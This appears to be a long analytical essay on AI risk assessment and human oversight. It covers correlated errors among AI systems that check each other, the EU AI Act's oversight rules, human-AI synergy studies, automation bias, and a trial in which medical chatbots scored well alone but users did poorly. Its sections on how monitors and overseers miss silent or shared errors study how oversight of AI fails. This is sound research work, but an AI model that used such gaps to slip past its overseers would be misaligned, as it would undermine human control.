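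In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found much stronger dependence among AI systems that check each other. They gave language models transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and asked which of two hinting conventions each player was using. Three copies of the same model served as the observers. Among players the models had evidence about, the error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. But the improvement came mostly from errors that the copies didn't share, so the proportion of players that all three misread fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15%.

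Teams of different Claude models did somewhat better, with a joint error rate of 7.5%, although their members were on average less accurate than Opus 5.5. A hospital that wants a second tool should therefore prefer one that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it makes more of them.

People share errors too. In forecasting tournament data that Beaumaster and Schrater analysed, three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Pairs who could see each other's forecasts were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams, while giving people the same training made no difference. People may have chosen their teams, so the team result is only a correlation, but it suggests that a second reader should form an opinion before seeing the first reader's.

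Shared errors can raise or lower the risk of harm, depending on how the steps fit together. If two steps each fail 20% of the time and harm follows only when both fail, going from independent to completely dependent failures raises the rate of harm from 4% to 20%. If harm follows when either fails, the same change lowers the rate from 36% to 20%, because the failures fall on the same cases. For example, a patient with a bleed needs the radiologist to find it and the ward doctor to act on it. If both tend to fail on the same busy nights, fewer patients are harmed in total than if the same number of failures were spread out.

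Radpour's calculation counts any warning as a success, so it leaves out false alarms. But a radiologist has to decide whether there is a bleed. For decisions like this, Guo and colleagues derive a threshold for the correlation between the human and the AI. Above it, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can outperform the better of the two. In tests with 4,000 human–AI pairs classifying images, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% in accuracy on average, and pairs above it gained nothing measurable. The simple formula for the threshold holds only when the human and the AI are about equally accurate and not much better than guessing, so a hospital couldn't use it as it stands.

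### A variable for how well the parts fit together

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, want to put such interactions into the risk equation directly. They found no existing risk formula that explicitly represents how people, AI and organisation work together. Their remedy is to multiply Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets by a new variable, socio-technical alignment (STA):

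R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here f is the likelihood of a scenario and c its consequences. STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. Below 1, the parts work well together and reduce the risk; at 1, they make no difference; above 1, they increase it. The value depends on three parts:

- Technical alignment, for example whether operators can tell what the AI does and where its limits are.
- Human alignment, which covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust in the system.
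- Organisational alignment, such as the safety culture and the quality of training.

All three have to be good before STA can fall below 1.

Flehmig and colleagues examine a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen (bunkering). An AI predicts whether, within 200 seconds, leaking hydrogen will become concentrated enough to burn. If it warns operators in time, they can act before an automatic emergency shutdown starts. Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data.

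Under the usual equation, the additions reduce risk because the AI will miss fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that this depends on the control room. If nobody explains the monitor properly, operators may not know what its alerts mean. Their job also becomes more complicated and requires more skill. Someone needs a procedure for deciding which to believe when the AI, the monitor and an experienced operator disagree. Without proper explanation, the extra skill and such a procedure, the design that looks safer could be more dangerous.

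This is a sensible warning, but the variable adds little to it. Flehmig and colleagues never assign a value to STA for either design, so the case can't show which is safer. They don't say how to combine the three parts or what evidence about training, for instance, would justify a value of 0.8 instead of 1.2. They acknowledge that the weighting is unresolved and that the case isn't a formal validation.

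Calibration might not be enough, because the form of the equation also causes problems. It applies a single factor to every scenario, but a change that makes radiologists more suspicious of the tool may prevent some missed bleeds while delaying patients whose flags were correct. STA can also at most double the risk, which is an arbitrary limit. In the joint failure example, a correlation of 0.3 and two changes in the person's behaviour more than tripled undetected hazards, from 6% to about 22%. If the likelihoods come from records of real operation, they already include the effects of poor training, which STA would then count twice.

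Flehmig and colleagues accept that the ordinary equation can include these influences through its likelihoods, but they worry that analysts will forget them. A checklist would deal with that. Before settling on a likelihood for each scenario, the team could ask what the operators understand, what they can do and what the organisation rewards.

### Can anyone know the probabilities?

Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that analysts multiply small probabilities as though the failures were independent and get impossibly small results. When toxic gas escaped at Bhopal, the vent scrubber, the flare tower, the water spouts, the refrigeration unit and several instruments were all out of operation. These failures had common causes in the plant's engineering and management, but an analysis that treated them as separate would make them look like a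 once-in-a-lifetime coincidence. Kroll and colleagues add that the small probabilities are often manufacturers' figures for properly maintained equipment.

Careful analysts can answer this part of the objection. Apostolakis says they pay particular attention to common causes, and the correlation formula can account for these once someone has measured r.

Design errors are harder to allow for. Leveson describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, one a backup for the other. A thorough risk assessment had correctly found that both were unlikely to fail together. But the indicator light showed only that the first valve had power, not that it had opened. When that valve stayed shut, the light came on anyway, so the operator didn't open the backup, and the system exploded. Nobody could have estimated the probability of a wiring error they hadn't noticed, and anyone who had noticed it would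 have fixed it.

Leveson also says there is no valid way to get probabilities for software, complex human decisions or safety culture. Apostolakis concedes most of this, listing human errors during accidents, software failures, safety culture and design errors as things quantitative assessment handles badly or not at all. These are also the most likely sources of trouble when people work with AI, so the method is weakest on this field's main risks.

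The two still disagree about what to do when good figures are missing. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". She describes a naval vessel that went into service after an official risk assessment, while the navy ignored an STPA analysis. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, much as one of the STPA scenarios had described.

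Kaplan and Garrick would reply that she is asking for a frequency, something people can count over many trials. They reserve the word "probability" for a degree of confidence, and illustrate it with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as that a coupon drawn at random will be numbered 632 or lower. They see a shortage of data as a reason to use probabilities, which let people say how unsure they are. This answers the objection that such numbers are meaningless, but people can state their confidence precisely and still be badly wrong.

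Apostolakis argues that engineers who refuse to estimate probabilities still rely on them when they decide that one failure needs a backup and another doesn't, but nobody has written those probabilities down or checked them. Before the first big study of reactor safety, in 1975, experts assumed that severe damage to a reactor core was extremely unlikely. The study's estimate was once in 10,000 to 100,000 years of operation per reactor, much more often than they had expected. Even so, he wants numbers to inform decisions only after independent experts have reviewed them, and never to settle decisions alone.

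Leveson also ranks risks, but she proposes using the strength of the available controls instead of likelihood. The strongest controls design the cause out of the system. Weaker ones, in descending order, make the cause rarer by design, detect it and limit the damage, or rely on training and procedures. Her team turned these judgments into weighted scores for two NASA projects. She acknowledges that this assumes stronger controls make the hazard less likely, but argues that it is a better assumption than expecting old failure rates to hold in a changed system.

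Her ranking is useful early in a design, when nobody has data. The hospital would follow it by changing the queue display instead of warning radiologists to be careful. The ranking is less useful when the budget is limited. Suppose the display would prevent a mistake that happens once in ten years, and a second night radiologist would prevent long waits that happen every week. The display is the stronger control, but the hospital should probably hire the radiologist. It can't reach that conclusion without knowing roughly how often each problem occurs.

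The shuttle's record offers some support to both sides. Apostolakis mentions old studies that apparently put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights. An early quantitative assessment put it between one in 230 and one in 76. By 2003, two shuttles had been lost in 113 flights, or one in 57. The older figure was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The loss rate was also slightly worse than the quantitative assessment's range, but two accidents are too few to show that the range was wrong.

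### Data that could settle the dispute

A hospital could measure joint failure directly. Radiologists would read the same scans with and without the tool, and the hospital would follow up the patients to count bleeds that both the radiologists and the tool missed. It would also record every correct warning that someone dismissed. About 200 bleeds would be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 6% from one of 11.5%. Measuring lower rates takes more bleeds. Geneva's six joint misses in 331 bleeds are compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 3.9%, and whether the department needs a second reader might depend on where in that range the rate falls.

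Researchers could test the value of the probabilities on systems that have already run for several years and kept good incident records. Separate teams would get only the original design documents. One would estimate probabilities, another would rank the scenarios by strength of control, and a third would rank them by judgment alone. If the probabilities predicted the order of the real incidents no better than the other two rankings, Leveson would be right that they add nothing, at least for incidents common enough to count. If they did better, her objection could hold only for rare disasters, where a direct test would take centuries. Success with common incidents would be only weak evidence that the probabilities work for rare disasters, because those are the most likely to come from a shared cause or a design error that nobody had listed.

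## Whether adding a person makes an AI system safer

When an organisation can't remove a risk from an AI system, it often assigns someone to watch the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate their work. The European Union requires human oversight by law.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces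 or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, which would normally include a head-CT tool. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted a separate route for medical technology, but its report *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the postponement deal kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. A separate Commission proposal, which the law firm Osborne Clarke describes, would stop those rules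 from applying directly to medical devices.

Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do, but not how many errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to such a requirement. A manufacturer could provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button, and the overseers might still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

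### Two layers and three time scales

Gaube and colleagues try to specify what effective oversight involves by separating a task layer from an oversight layer. At the hospital, the task layer contains the tool, the radiologists who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and can intervene, along with their own software, time and authority. One person can have a role in both. A radiologist does the task when she reads a scan, and she also oversees the tool when she corrects its output.

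Oversight happens on at least three levels. In real time, a radiologist corrects one of an AI tool's outputs before it harms a patient. At the systemic level, a safety officer looks at results over weeks and may have the tool retrained or restricted. At the compliance level, someone enforces regulations and contracts.

Some failures are visible only at the slower levels. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses see one patient at a time, so they could not easily notice how often it failed overall.

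Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective:

- Handover: the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection: the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

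Even handover can fail, as in the Uber crash, where the operator had almost no time to take over. People may also lose the skill they need. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% during the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall, since nobody assigned the clinics at random.

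Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. The template is useful for planning, but they didn't measure whether using it reduced harm.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

The broadest evidence on performance comes from a self-updating meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which AI agents search for new experiments and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Their 2024 meta-analysis, which dealt mostly with older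 kinds of AI, found 0.64 and −0.23 for the same comparisons. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the pattern has held through a large change in the technology.

The negative figure is a reason to leave out the person only if the AI did better alone. If the person did better alone, it is a reason not to add the AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which the AI did better alone. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

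The average is also a poor guide to any one system, because results varied widely between experiments. Synergy was greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

Most experiments can't show whether a person improves on the AI, because they don't test the AI alone. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial is strong evidence for giving AI to radiologists, but it had no group where the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

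The same applies to the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients. For each patient, one cardiologist used Google's medical AI system AMIE and another worked without it. Specialists who didn't know which cardiologist had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

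O'Sullivan and colleagues add that, with cardiologists overseeing the AI, its hallucinations (invented facts) were "most often identified". The trial didn't measure what share of the hallucinations the cardiologists caught. The cardiologists themselves reported the hallucinations, including clinically significant ones in 6.5% of cases, and the researchers don't say how many, if any, went unnoticed.

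### What people do when the AI is wrong

An overseer can correct an AI only when it is wrong, so Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separately analysed the questions that the AI got wrong. They used data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%, and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. People did better with the AI even on questions that it couldn't solve alone.

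In a second dataset, 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation from an AI but couldn't reply. The advice helped them when it was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working without it. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap between the two datasets, but conversation also lets people respond to a doubtful answer, such as by asking the AI to check a step. The head-CT tool gives one-way advice, so the second result is more relevant to the hospital.

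Experiments with radiologists suggest how large the effect can be. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of that drop would occur without automation bias, because readers also lose the help of correct advice. The AI was simulated, its error rate was much higher than in real use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that expertise doesn't make people immune, but its results can't be used to predict how often radiologists would be misled in a clinic.

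A smaller study is closer to the hospital's problem of unflagged bleeds. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The hospital's claim G-3 is that the radiologist will catch bleeds the tool misses. If a missing flag affects radiologists in the same way, the hospital can't support this claim with the 89% catch rate from Geneva, because the trainees there never saw the tool's output.

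Making people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, may not be enough to protect them from it. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked on six written cases. Those who received seriously wrong AI advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison, but it didn't eliminate the bias.

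Overseers can also reject good advice or introduce their own biases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of those chosen had actually performed. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

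The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this bias, and the generic one turned it into a bias against women. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

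Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI, which is true in comparison with people deciding alone. But if the generic AI had made every choice itself, its bias towards men would probably have had more effect, because the professionals often ignored its advice. They weakened the effect of the fair AI's advice in the same way. Whether they made the outcome fairer therefore depends on which AI they were overseeing, and the experiment suggests that they didn't adjust to the difference.

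### When the two together beat the AI

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives exact conditions for synergy. Suppose the person and the AI each form an answer, and someone then makes a final decision. The final decision improves on the AI when it corrects a wrong answer, and does worse when it replaces a right one. So:

Team accuracy − AI accuracy = P(AI wrong, final answer right) − P(AI right, final answer wrong)

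If nobody changes an answer on which the person and the AI agree, the final answer differs from the AI's only when the person overrules the AI. The team is then more accurate than the AI if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it, a condition called Human Correction. To be more accurate than the person as well, the team needs Algorithmic Correction, which means that the AI is right more often than wrong when its answer prevails over the person's. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction guarantees Algorithmic Correction.

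In the earlier invented test with 1,000 scans, radiologists corrected 16 of the tool's errors and changed 10 of its right answers to wrong ones. The net gain of six scans is the 0.6 points of synergy. If the radiologists tended to make the same errors as the tool, they would correct fewer of them.

The paper applies these conditions to seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts. The first three studies found synergy.

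| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | AI wrong, final answer right | AI right, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 of 64 (86%) | 25 of 224 (11%) |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 of 869 (63%) | 360 of 3,467 (10%) |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 of 860 (39%) | 360 of 3,620 (10%) |
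| Knee injuries | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 of 306 (66%) | 249 of 1,242 (20%) |
| Heart rhythms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 of 252 (29%) | 102 of 588 (17%) |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 of 852 (49%) | 702 of 4,297 (16%) |

The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four studies without synergy. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in those studies, doctors whose first diagnosis was right kept it against wrong advice 85–91% of the time, compared with only 64% in the colorectal study, which did find synergy. The counts suggest that doctors in the four studies did worse than the AI mainly because they also kept their wrong diagnoses. In the knee study, when only the AI was right, doctors rejected its answer in 238 of 284 cases.

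Doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis may be more stubborn than radiologists who see a flag before they look at the scan. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, and the two that used a real one both found synergy. The seven studies therefore illustrate the conditions better than they show how often hospitals meet them.

The conditions under which an overseer helps become harder to meet as AI improves. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 cases in 10,000. An overseer who corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrules 1% of the right answers removes 50 errors and introduces 99 new ones. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 200 right answers.

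### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information, authority, a practical way to act, and time to assess the evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that without these, approval becomes largely a formality.

A person reviewing an AI system's work can catch an error only if the information they see reveals it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves an AI agent's general plan can't catch a mistake in its details. For example, a manager might approve a plan to delete old test records without seeing that one command names the live database.

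People also need some sign that they should look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed every check. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, so they would have looked careful in a log of their activity. In earlier interviews, one user described what happens after a run of good results: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

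Human oversight therefore works much better for errors that a simple check makes visible than for errors that look like normal output. At the hospital, the 40-minute timer makes a long wait visible, but nothing draws attention to a faint bleed that the tool has missed.

The authority to switch off an AI system is of little use without another way to do its work. A head of department may be allowed to switch the tool off, but if the hospital has cut a night radiologist because of the tool, switching it off could leave even more scans unread. Article 14 requires a system to stop in a safe state, but whether a safe state exists may depend on which staff are on duty.

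Safety also depends on who oversees the AI. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work well with AI overlaps only partly with the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew collaborated with it more effectively, but were no better at solving problems alone. A hospital that chose overseers only by their accuracy without the AI might pick the wrong people.

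Agents make this harder because they act quickly and in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, since reviewing the finished output misses errors and some actions are irreversible. Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight is always feasible when many agents interact, and suggest that such systems may also need guardrails before deployment. A simple program could combine guardrails with oversight by letting an agent read any file but pausing it before it deletes one, so that a person has only a few important decisions to make.

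### False confidence and rare disasters

Critics of human oversight worry about its modest benefits, but more about what organisations do because they believe in it. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can create an illusion of control, and that organisations can make them scapegoats by holding them responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Organisations may also use an overseer to replace a stronger safeguard, as Uber did when it relied on its operator instead of automatic emergency braking. This can make a system more dangerous than it would be with working automatic brakes and no overseer.

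Defenders of human oversight reply that most of the evidence against it measures average accuracy, when oversight should be judged by whether it reduces harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act intends oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other precautions. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A safeguard can reduce harm even if it lowers average accuracy.

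Suppose an agent approves 10,000 payments, two of which are frauds that would cost £1 million each. An overseer stops one of the frauds but wrongly blocks 20 good payments, at a cost of £500 each. The overseer has added 19 mistakes overall but saved the company £990,000. In the knee study, the doctors fixed 203 of the AI's errors and introduced 249 new ones. This lowered accuracy, but it would still have reduced total harm if the errors they fixed were, on average, at least 23% more harmful than the ones they introduced.

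Defenders of human oversight are right that overseers should be judged by whether they catch rare, disastrous errors, not by their average accuracy. This weakens any argument that goes directly from negative synergy to removing the person. But the defenders haven't shown that overseers do catch these errors. An overseer who catches many ordinary errors may still miss a disastrous one, especially if it looks normal and comes after months without a problem. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so the rarity of disastrous errors is a reason to expect overseers to be inattentive when one occurs.

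The critics' case is also incomplete, because false confidence does harm only if an organisation gives something up because of it. A hospital that adds a second reader and keeps its timer, staffing and audits has lost little if the reader is mediocre. But if it adds the reader so that it can use a less accurate tool, it needs good evidence that the reader catches what the tool misses.

### An experiment on rare errors

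*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight have mostly used artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. An experiment during ordinary work would be more informative. A group of hospitals could plant missed bleeds in the queue, as in the test for claim G-3, but at a realistic rate of perhaps one scan in 500. Radiologists would know about the experiment but not which scans were tests. The hospitals would randomly assign departments either to see the tool's flags or to have them hidden. The tool would still order the queue in the departments with hidden flags, but with unflagged scans mixed in so that radiologists couldn't tell from a scan's position whether it had been flagged.

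To distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 40%, each group would need about 42 planted bleeds, which means about 21,000 scans. Each group would need more if radiologists differ greatly. Testing the AI alone would require no extra patients, because the hospitals could record its output before anyone saw it and work out what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

The researchers would weight each error by the harm it could do, and count the errors radiologists corrected in time and the right outputs they overruled. They would also have to follow the managers for a year or two to see whether departments with an overseer cut staff, accepted a less accurate tool or stopped auditing.

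If radiologists caught most of the severe errors even when errors were this rare, and managers left the other safeguards alone, the critics would be wrong about this kind of oversight, regardless of average accuracy. If the catch rate fell sharply when errors were rare, or managers cut other safeguards by more than the radiologists made up for, the hospital would be safer spending the money on something else. The result would apply to missed bleeds, not to an agent that can delete a database. Overseers of such an agent would need a separate test, based on the kinds of errors it could make.

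## Whether tests predict how the system behaves in use

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial of AI models that give medical advice to the public (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The models did very well at naming likely conditions when tested alone, but people who used them did badly. The usual tests before release would not have predicted this.

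Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two scenarios each, and asked them to choose an action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

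| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, and the two groups chose the right action about equally often. Differences between the models also disappeared when people used them. When tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group.

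### Where the exchange broke down

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, on average about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. People then often left the relevant condition out of their final answers, so the share of final answers that included one was at least another 34 points lower.

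Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model could answer.

The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid bleed in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The message that got the correct advice, reproduced in the New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), described the headache as sudden and "the worst headache ever". Bean told the newspaper that "very small words make very big differences".

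In a consultation, the doctor's questions would bring out many of the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. A test that gives the model a complete case can't show whether the model would have asked the right questions.

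People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Answers got credit for naming at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, so people's answers may have scored lower than the models' suggestions partly because they were shorter. The results for choosing an action aren't affected, because everyone chose exactly one.

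### Why simulated patients didn't reveal the problem

Bean and colleagues also ran 300 conversations in which another language model played the patient. On average, these simulated patients reproduced about half of the fall in accuracy at naming conditions and none of the fall in accuracy at choosing an action. They also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten runs or in none.

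A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard, but this one barely did. Its scores for choosing an action only weakly predicted the human scores, and its scores for naming conditions didn't predict them at all. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest relationship. Model scores on 236 multiple-choice medical exam questions about the same conditions, picked from a standard benchmark, were no better at predicting the human scores. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

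*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a larger comparison, between 31 simulated users and 451 people, on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. AI agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with people, apparently because the simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity. More capable models weren't necessarily better at imitating users, so progress in AI won't solve the problem by itself. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing tasks. Combining pairs of simulators that behave differently was a first step towards closing it.

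### Newer models and later trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three they tested. The trial is still good evidence that a high score alone doesn't guarantee good results with users, but it can't show how often today's chatbots mislead people. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether their users would do better too.

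Later studies have more mixed results, but the ones below don't repeat the comparison with current models and ordinary members of the public. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, which tested 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of suggestions, the two steps that went wrong for the public.

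Studies of real patients are encouraging but provide weaker evidence. Xi (2026), on the medical news site *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after consulting an AI symptom checker. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which physicians watched every conversation. No conversation met the preset criteria for stopping it, but physicians stepped in to correct or add something in up to six conversations. The study had no comparison group and tested a chatbot with a physician watching, which is a different system from one that a patient uses alone at home.

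Some newer products still make errors that users don't cause. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. When friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that strong models also change their advice when the wording of a patient's message changes in medically irrelevant ways.

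### Adding people to the tests

Researchers had called for broader tests well before this trial. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided evaluation into three layers: the AI's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the AI gets facts wrong. An interaction test measures whether people believe the errors, which may depend on how the application labels AI content. An impact study measures whether public trust in the media changes, which also depends on fact-checkers and other institutions.

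Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues developed the second layer in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2025). They argue that most safety tests are static, because the tests judge single responses to prepared prompts. A student who talks to an AI companion every day for months might become dependent on it, even though each reply would pass a safety test. Such tests are also designed for a "universal user", although people differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind.

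An interactive evaluation follows whole conversations and measures what happens to the person. Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to first identify what the user is trying to do, then specify how the AI's behaviour might affect the user's beliefs, feelings or actions, and then measure that effect. Researchers can use live participants, records of real conversations or simulated users. Live studies give the most control. Records of real conversations show natural behaviour and may contain rare events, but they don't show what the same people would have done without the AI.

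*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) arranges these options in three tiers, so that developers don't have to run a human trial for every version.

| Tier | Who takes part | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone benchmark | The AI alone | Low, fast and easy to scale | Screen for basic capability |
| Surrogate test | The AI and a simulated person | Moderate | Improve how the AI works with people |
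| Team test | The AI and real people | High and slow | Assess a system that is close to deployment |

The second tier is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated people probably underrepresent biases, tiredness, emotions and the variety of real users, and recommend using them only for early screening. But if simulated patients rank two designs in the wrong order at that stage, the developer may drop the better one before any real person tries it.

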